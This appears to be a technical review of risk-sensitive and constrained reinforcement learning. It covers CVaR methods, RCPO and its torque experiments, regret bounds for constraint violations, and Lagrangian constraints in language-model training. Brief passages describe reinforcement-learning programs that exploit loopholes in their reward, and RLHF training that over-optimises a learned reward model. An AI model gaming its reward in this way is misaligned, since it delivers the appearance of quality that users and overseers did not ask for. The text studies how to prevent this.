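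This shows that the gradient works as derived, in a game whose scoring the researchers had changed to create the trade-off. The policy used only the current board, although the best policy for CVaR may also depend on the score so far, since that score affects which risks are worth taking.

The method also wastes data. At α = 0.05, only 50 of the 1,000 games affect each update, and at α = 0.01, only two of 200 do. For the second case, Tamar and colleagues used importance sampling, which draws bad runs more often and then reweights them to correct for the oversampling. Training converged more than twice as fast, but the technique needs a simulator whose transition probabilities the researcher can change.

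### CVaR as protection against model error

So far risk and model error have been separate problems. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, a paper Mannor co-wrote, proved that CVaR addresses a form of both. Imagine an opponent who multiplies each transition probability by a factor δ, subject to two rules. The results must still be valid probabilities, and the factors along any single run must multiply to at most η. Then

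CVaR at level 1/η = min over allowed δ of E(return under the altered probabilities)

The probability of a run is the product of its transition probabilities, so the opponent can make any run at most η times as likely. The opponent does the most damage by multiplying the probabilities of the worst runs by η until they add up to one, which takes exactly the worst fraction 1/η of runs.

In the example with returns of 0, 5 and 10, η = 5 lets the opponent raise the probabilities of 0 and 5 from 0.1 to 0.5 each, which reduces the probability of 10 to zero. The expected return falls to 2.5, which is the CVaR at 0.2. Suppose these returns arise in two steps. The first step goes badly with probability 0.2, in which case the second gives 0 or 5 with equal probability. Making the first step certain to go badly multiplies that probability by 5, which uses the entire budget, so the probabilities in the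 second step stay equal. With η = 10, the opponent could also double the probability of 0 in the second step, and the expected return would be 0.

Under this budget, not every step can have the worst outcome, and for this reason Chow and colleagues present CVaR as a less conservative alternative to rectangular uncertainty sets. The limit on the number of deviations in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* has a similar effect.

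However, the opponent must be able to remember the whole run. The paper's formula lets each factor depend only on the previous state, which is not always enough. Suppose two fair coin flips each pay 1 dollar for heads, and the process always passes through the same state between them. The CVaR of the total at level 0.75 is 0.67 dollars, but an opponent who doesn't remember the first flip can lower the expected return only to 0.83 dollars.

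How much the theorem protects against an ordinary estimation error depends on how often the error can recur. If the catalogue firm's retention probability is 0.75 instead of 0.8, the chance of lapsing is 1.25 times as high as the firm thinks. A customer lapses only once, so no run's factors multiply to more than 1.25, and CVaR at level 0.8 covers the error. If each mailing earns exactly 2.80 dollars, this CVaR is 7.61 dollars for "always mail". This is below the 8.62 dollars the policy would really earn because the budget also allows for worse models. But if an equally misjudged event could happen ten times in a run, the factors could reach 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3, and covering the error would require CVaR at a level of about 0.11. CVaR at any level fails to cover transitions that the model wrongly treats as impossible.

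### An algorithm that promises too much

Chow and colleagues also proposed an algorithm to find the best CVaR policy. They added the current risk level, a number between 0 and 1, to the state. After each transition, the algorithm multiplies the level by the opponent's factor for that transition. A version of the Bellman equation links the values at different levels. One computation would then give the optimal policy for every level.

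They tested it on a vehicle crossing a grid of 3,312 cells with 80 obstacles, where each move had a 5 per cent chance of going astray. They planned on one map, then moved each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5. In 400 trials the risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times, while the policy for CVaR at α = 0.11 failed 5 times. The cost of its successful routes was about 4 per cent higher. This is good evidence that caution about bad luck can also protect against a wrong map. It doesn't test the theorem, because moving an obstacle changes what happens in a cell, not the probability of reaching it.

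Other researchers widely adopted the algorithm until Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, found that it can fail to find the best policy however finely it divides the risk levels. Their counterexample has a single decision. The process starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the policy can choose a guaranteed reward of 0 or a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The objective is CVaR at α = 0.5.

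With the certain 0, the worst half of outcomes averages 0. With the gamble, the worst half consists of −50 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.3, which averages −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the algorithm computes 4.

The algorithm gets the order of moves wrong. A real policy commits to an action in state 1, and the opponent then chooses how much weight to put on that state. In the algorithm, the opponent chooses the weight first, and the algorithm then picks the best action for that weight. If the opponent puts all the weight on state 1, the gamble counts at its mean of 40, so the algorithm picks it. If the weight is low, only the gamble's bad outcomes count, so the algorithm picks the certain 0. The opponent's best choice is a weight of 0.6, which gives 4. But no actual policy can base its action on the weight, because the weight exists only in the calculation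 and a decision maker cannot observe it.

The objection applies to the algorithm but not to the theorem, which concerns a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues give a new proof that the step-by-step decomposition is correct in that case. The grid results are still valid as measurements, since Chow and colleagues ran the policies directly, but their claim to have found the optimal policy no longer holds. The direction of the error matters most for safety, because the algorithm can report a better worst case than any policy achieves.

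Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, asked whether a repair was possible. They found an MDP in which no single policy that tracks the risk level is optimal for every starting level. A better algorithm can't change this, so one such policy can't, in general, provide the optimal solutions for all levels at once. They advise training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

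### What has replaced it

No new algorithm has taken over the role that Chow and colleagues intended for theirs. The sound exact method is an older one, which adds the accumulated reward to the state. It starts from another formula for CVaR:

CVaR = max over z of [ z − E[max(z − R, 0)] / α ]

For the returns of 0, 5 and 10, z = 5 gives 5 − 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, as before. If the state records the reward so far, fixing z leaves an ordinary MDP with a penalty at the end for any shortfall below z. The planner solves this MDP for different values of z and keeps the best solution. The order of choosing z and the policy doesn't matter because both are maximisations, whereas the faulty algorithm swapped the order of a maximum and a minimum.

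Tracking accumulated reward makes the state space much larger. A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, and Chow and colleagues needed only 21 grid points for it, but accumulated reward has no such natural range. For large problems, the remaining option is the policy gradient, which the objection doesn't affect but which guarantees only a local optimum.

Hau and colleagues also show that tracking risk levels does work for value at risk, which is the quantile q itself. But value at risk doesn't measure how bad the outcomes below q are, so it is a poor substitute when those outcomes are disastrous.

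The link between risk and robustness has lasted better than the algorithm. In his 2026 lecture notes, Grand-Clément calls the link well known and states it for all coherent risk measures, which include CVaR but not variance. Each of these measures equals the worst expected return over some set of reweighted probabilities.

### Learning from the good runs

A weakness of the CVaR gradient is that the program learns from it only which behaviour to avoid, not which to imitate. Runs outside the worst fraction get no weight, and every run inside it has a return R of at most q, so its weight R − q is negative or zero.

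Suppose a robot in a maze reaches the exit in 10 per cent of its runs, for a return of 10, and otherwise gets 0. At α = 0.05 the worst runs all return 0, so q is 0, every weight is zero, and the robot learns nothing from its successes. The true CVaR is also 0 until the success rate passes 95 per cent, so more samples would not help. The CVaR is 4 at a success rate of 97 per cent, but a gradient method starting from 10 per cent can't move towards it because the gradient there is zero.

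Greenberg, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this "blindness to success" and prove that under certain conditions it traps standard methods. To fix it, they start training with α near 1, so that successful runs count, and gradually lower it to the target. A separate sampler picks difficult conditions, such as heavy traffic for a simulated car, more often than they occur naturally. The program therefore trains in bad conditions but learns from the runs that succeed in them. The method improved the worst outcomes in maze navigation, driving and allocating computer servers, including in cases where the standard risk-averse gradient failed completely.

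The sampler also wastes less data. If a hazard appears in 5 per cent of runs and the sampler raises this to 50 per cent, a batch of 1,000 runs contains 500 relevant cases instead of 50. To use it, the designer must control the training conditions and know how often they occur in reality, which is feasible in a simulator but rarely with real patients or customers.

In *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (2023), Greenberg, Mannor, Chechik and Meirom extended the idea to meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. A good average over tasks can hide poor results on the hard ones, so they maximised the average return over the worst fraction of tasks. Their method identifies the harder tasks during training and samples them more often, and it can be added to existing meta-learning algorithms. They proved that restricting ordinary gradient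 updates to the worst tasks avoids the bias caused by restricting them to the worst runs. In tests on navigation and simulated robot control, the method raised returns on the hard tasks. The protection covers only the kinds of task that the designer included in training.

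## Constraints and Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

Robust and risk-sensitive methods take the reward as given. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) started from the problem that a program that maximises reward often learns to exploit loopholes and mistakes in the reward itself. In one standard simulation, where a humanoid robot should walk as far as it can, the designers reward forward speed and not falling, and penalise energy use and hitting the floor too hard. They find the weight for each term by training the robot repeatedly. Tessler and colleagues wanted to replace some of this tuning with an explicit limit.

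### A limit instead of a price

A constrained MDP has a cost c(s,a) and a threshold α in addition to the usual reward. The goal is to maximise the expected return J_R while keeping J_C ≤ α, where J_C is the expected value of the constrained quantity, such as total cost or average cost per step.

Suppose the catalogue firm may send each customer only 2 catalogues on average, with later mailings discounted in the same way as later rewards. Always mailing uses 1/0.28 = 3.57 mailings, which exceeds the limit. The best policy within the limit is to mail an active customer with probability 0.71 each month. This uses exactly 2 mailings and earns 8.24 dollars, compared with 10 for always mailing and 6 for never mailing.

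The common alternative is a fixed penalty, which here means charging a set price for each mailing. Always mailing is still the best policy if the price is below 1.12 dollars, and never mailing is best if it is higher. At exactly 1.12 dollars, these two policies and every mixture of them tie, so no fixed price reliably leads to the policy the firm wants. A limit is also easier to choose, since a firm is more likely to know how many catalogues it can send than what price would produce that number.

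### Three speeds of learning

Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO) learns the price during training. It uses the Lagrangian, a standard way to turn a constrained problem into an unconstrained one:

L(λ,θ) = J_R − λ (J_C − α)

The policy parameters θ move to increase L, and the Lagrange multiplier λ, which can't be negative, moves to decrease it. After each measurement of the cost, the update is

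λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − α))

where η is a step size. If λ is 1.00, η is 0.1 and the firm always mails, the new λ is 1.00 + 0.1 × (3.57 − 2) = 1.16. This is above 1.12, so the firm should now stop mailing. If it stops completely, its cost is zero and the next update gives 1.16 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.96, at which point mailing pays again.

RCPO changes λ in much smaller steps. In one experiment, λ started at 0.6 and η was 0.000025, so a crash rate 4 percentage points above the limit would raise λ by 0.000001 in one step.

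An actor-critic method trains the policy on the penalised reward r − λc. The critic updates fastest, the policy more slowly, and the penalty weight λ slowest. The critic can therefore evaluate a nearly fixed policy, and the policy can adapt to a nearly constant λ.

A critic relies on the Bellman equation, which works for discounted sums but not for an average over a whole run. Tessler and colleagues therefore had the critic estimate the discounted sum of the costs instead, and used that estimate to guide the policy. They still updated λ from the true constraint, measured over complete runs.

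The discounted average can differ from the true average. Suppose a robot uses 10 per cent of its maximum torque (turning force) for 100 steps and 40 per cent for the next 900. The true average is 37 per cent. With γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 63 per cent of the weight, so the discounted average is only 21 per cent. A program that checked the discounted average would accept this robot under a limit of 25 per cent. RCPO adjusts λ using the true average, which exceeds the limit, so λ keeps rising.

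### What the theorem assumes

Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges, with probability one, to a policy that meets the constraint. Their main assumption is that every local minimum of the discounted penalty, meaning a policy whose penalty no small change can reduce, also meets the constraint. Minimizing the penalty alone, from any starting point, would therefore have to lead to a policy that meets the constraint.

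"Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" gives the example of a robot that applies no torque, which satisfies any torque limit. If gradient descent can reach that policy from any starting point, the algorithm is guaranteed to find a policy within the limit. This assumption is hard to check for a neural network. The paper acknowledges that when it fails, the algorithm may settle on a policy that breaks the limit. The theorem also does not guarantee any level of reward, so a robot that never moves would satisfy it.

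Another doubt is that, in the catalogue firm example, λ can approach 1.12 while the policy keeps switching between always mailing and never mailing. The proof treats the policy as having settled for each value of λ, and here it settles on always mailing when λ is below 1.12 and on never mailing when λ is above.

### The rover and the six robots

The first test was a small grid in which a Mars rover had to reach a goal without hitting rocks. The shorter routes passed more rocks, and the rover moved at random 5 per cent of the time. The constraint limited the probability of a crash to 1 per cent in one version and 50 per cent in the other. In both, RCPO learned faster and more steadily than a direct Lagrangian method that had no critic and learned from complete runs.

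The second test used six simulated robots. Tessler and colleagues limited average torque to 25 per cent to prolong the life of the motors. They compared RCPO with training without a penalty and training with fixed penalty weights of 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. Each cell below gives the average torque, then the reward.

| Robot | No penalty | Fixed weight 0.1 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
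| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

The results support the criticism of fixed weights. With a weight of 0.1, Swimmer and Humanoid exceeded the limit, while HalfCheetah stayed well under it but received no reward. RCPO used the same settings for every robot and came close to the limit on five of them.

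But it met the torque limit only on Swimmer, Humanoid and Ant. The paper calls the other results "near feasible", although its graphs mark a result as valid only at or below the threshold. An extra 1 or 2 percentage points of torque would hardly matter for motor wear, but a similar excess could matter a lot if the limit marked the point where danger began.

Walker is the clearest failure. A policy trained without any penalty already met the limit and earned 3,364, so λ should have stayed near zero. RCPO earned 592 and finished slightly over the limit. Perhaps torque was higher early in training and pushed λ up, and the policy never recovered, but the published results don't show whether this happened. The fixed weights were also weak baselines, because anyone tuning by hand would have tried something between 0.00001 and 0.1. The experiments used simulated robots, the kind of benchmark Mannor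 criticised in 2023.

Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found similar results when they ran RCPO on eight navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, using *OmniSafe*, their software library for safe reinforcement learning. RCPO exceeded the limit on six tasks, with costs of up to 45. The standard unconstrained method PPO had costs between 56 and 374 on the same tasks, so the constraint clearly lowered costs. Constrained Policy Optimization, a 2017 method that controls the cost of each policy update, exceeded the limit on all eight. Lower cost could also mean failing at the task. In one case RCPO cut the cost from 313 to 42, but the reward fell from 21 to −1. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark that uses the same library, tests several other Lagrangian methods but not RCPO.

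### Averages and specified costs

Even a policy that meets its constraint exactly does so only on average. If half of a robot's runs use 10 per cent torque and half use 40, the average is 25, which satisfies a limit of 25 per cent. A limit on the CVaR of the cost would restrict the worst runs, but the experiments didn't include one.

Someone also has to specify the cost. A torque limit protects the motors, but it doesn't prevent a robot from exploiting a loophole that uses little torque. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), which Mankowitz co-wrote, lists constraints and poorly specified rewards as two of nine separate obstacles. Separating them seems right, because a constraint closes only the loopholes that a designer has thought of. The paper also says a system should "never or rarely" violate constraints,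 which is a stricter standard than a limit on an average.

### Violations during learning

The convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that the constraints hold during training. This matters little in a simulator, but a program that learns on a real system can do damage before it converges. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) studied how much constraint violation accumulates during learning in small MDPs whose transition probabilities, rewards and costs are initially unknown.

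Their strongest method keeps a confidence range around every estimate. Before each episode, it finds the best policy under the most favourable model within those ranges, using the lowest plausible costs. This is the opposite of robust planning. Optimism leads the program to try actions it knows little about, and some of them will break the limit.

The planning step is a linear program. Its variables are the probabilities of each state and action at each step, and both the return and the cost are linear in them. With high probability, the total violation over K episodes is at most of order

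√(S N H⁴ K)

ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow with K in the same way. S is the number of states, N the largest number of possible next states and H the number of steps in an episode. The total keeps growing, but only as √K, so the bound on the average violation per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples.

This total counts only the episodes that break the limit. For Lagrangian methods, Efroni and colleagues could bound only the signed total, in which an episode well under the limit can cancel one that exceeds it. Suppose the catalogue firm alternates between always mailing and never mailing for 100 rounds. It exceeds its limit by 1.57 mailings per customer in 50 rounds and stays 2 below it in the other 50. The excesses add up to 79 mailings per customer, but the signed total is −21, which would suggest that the firm kept within its limit.

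They thought that the weakness came from the Lagrangian approach and not just from their proof, and noted that nobody had analysed methods such as RCPO in this way. The method with the stronger guarantee scales poorly, however, because even the smaller of their two linear programs needs a variable for every combination of state, action and step. That is 1,536 variables for a problem with 64 states, two actions and 12 steps, but a robot with a camera would need far too many for the method to be practical.

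They left open whether a Lagrangian method could avoid the cancellation. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) presented one that does but requires heavy computation, and Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) presented an efficient one in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. They trace the problem to oscillation, in which the average of all the policies converges but the latest policy may not.

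Their solution adds a small bonus for randomness in the policy and a term that keeps λ from growing too large. With the bonus, the catalogue firm's best policy would change gradually as λ passed 1.12 rather than jumping from one extreme to the other. In simple simulations, violations kept accumulating under the ordinary method but levelled off under the new one. The proof covers only small finite problems, so the question remains open for neural networks.

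### Constrained training of language models

Developers of language models face the same choice between weights and limits. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats writing as a constrained MDP, in which each next token (a word or part of a word) is an action and harmful behaviour is a cost. Safe RLHF, a method for reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains one model to score how good a response is and another to score how harmful it is, then maximises the first score while limiting the second. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that the limit should ideally apply to every possible response, but that this problem is too hard to solve with neural networks, so developers limit the average harm score instead.

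In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) adapted learned multipliers to GRPO, a popular way to train language models. GRPO has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

This is a problem for RCPO, which forms r − λc first. After the division, the effective weight of the cost depends on how much costs and rewards vary within the group, as well as on λ. Raising one multiplier can also change the influence of every other term. Girgis and colleagues instead standardise the reward and each cost separately before combining them.

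They tested this on a model that plans driving routes, with a target of 99 per cent compliance for each constraint. On real scenes, the constraint raised the share of plans that stayed on the drivable area from 79 to 93 per cent, while equal fixed weights, with the same standardisation, reduced it to 66 per cent. As with the simulated robots, the constraint worked much better than an untuned penalty but still missed its target. Compliance reached 96 per cent for avoiding collisions and 98.9 per cent for driving in the right direction.

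In a second test, the reward favoured short solutions to school mathematics problems, which can make a model's answers less accurate. With fixed weights, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote answers averaging 127 tokens and got 77 per cent right. When correctness was a constraint, its answers averaged 257 tokens and it got 89 per cent right.

Girgis and colleagues don't cite the RCPO paper. They share its technique and its complaint about hand-picked weights, but this is not evidence of influence, because researchers were applying Lagrange multipliers to constrained MDPs at least as early as 2005. Several other projects from 2026 use the same idea:

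- *SafeDojo* (2026) builds on the work of Girgis and colleagues to train robots that follow instructions in language.
- *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) gives each spending budget its own multiplier, which rises when agents overspend too often and falls when they do so less often than allowed.
- Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the language model unchanged and use a multiplier to choose among its outputs. They estimate it once, from a small set of examples.

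The old objections apply here as well. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that the usual guarantees hold only for an average of the policies produced during training, and that a large model's parameters can't be averaged. It returns to a fixed penalty, but applies it only to cost above the threshold. This is better than an ordinary fixed penalty. For the catalogue firm, any weight above 1.12 would make exactly 2 mailings the best choice. But the weight still has to be large enough, and the limit still applies to average cost.

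In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) limit the share of safety prompts on which further training makes a model worse by more than a set amount, instead of limiting the average loss. In their main experiments, no more than 5 per cent of prompts could get worse by over 0.1. Suppose that training makes a model worse by 1 unit on 10 per cent of prompts and leaves the rest unchanged. The average loss is 0.1, so a limit of 0.1 on the average would accept the model, but the 5 per cent limit would reject it.

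Constraints can also limit how far training exploits flaws in the reward. When a learned model supplies the reward, training against it for too long raises the score while the real quality of the answers falls. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that raises the score only up to the point where quality starts to fall. The researchers find that point by training without the limit and comparing the scores with those of a second, more trusted model, so the method requires a better measure of quality than the reward itself.
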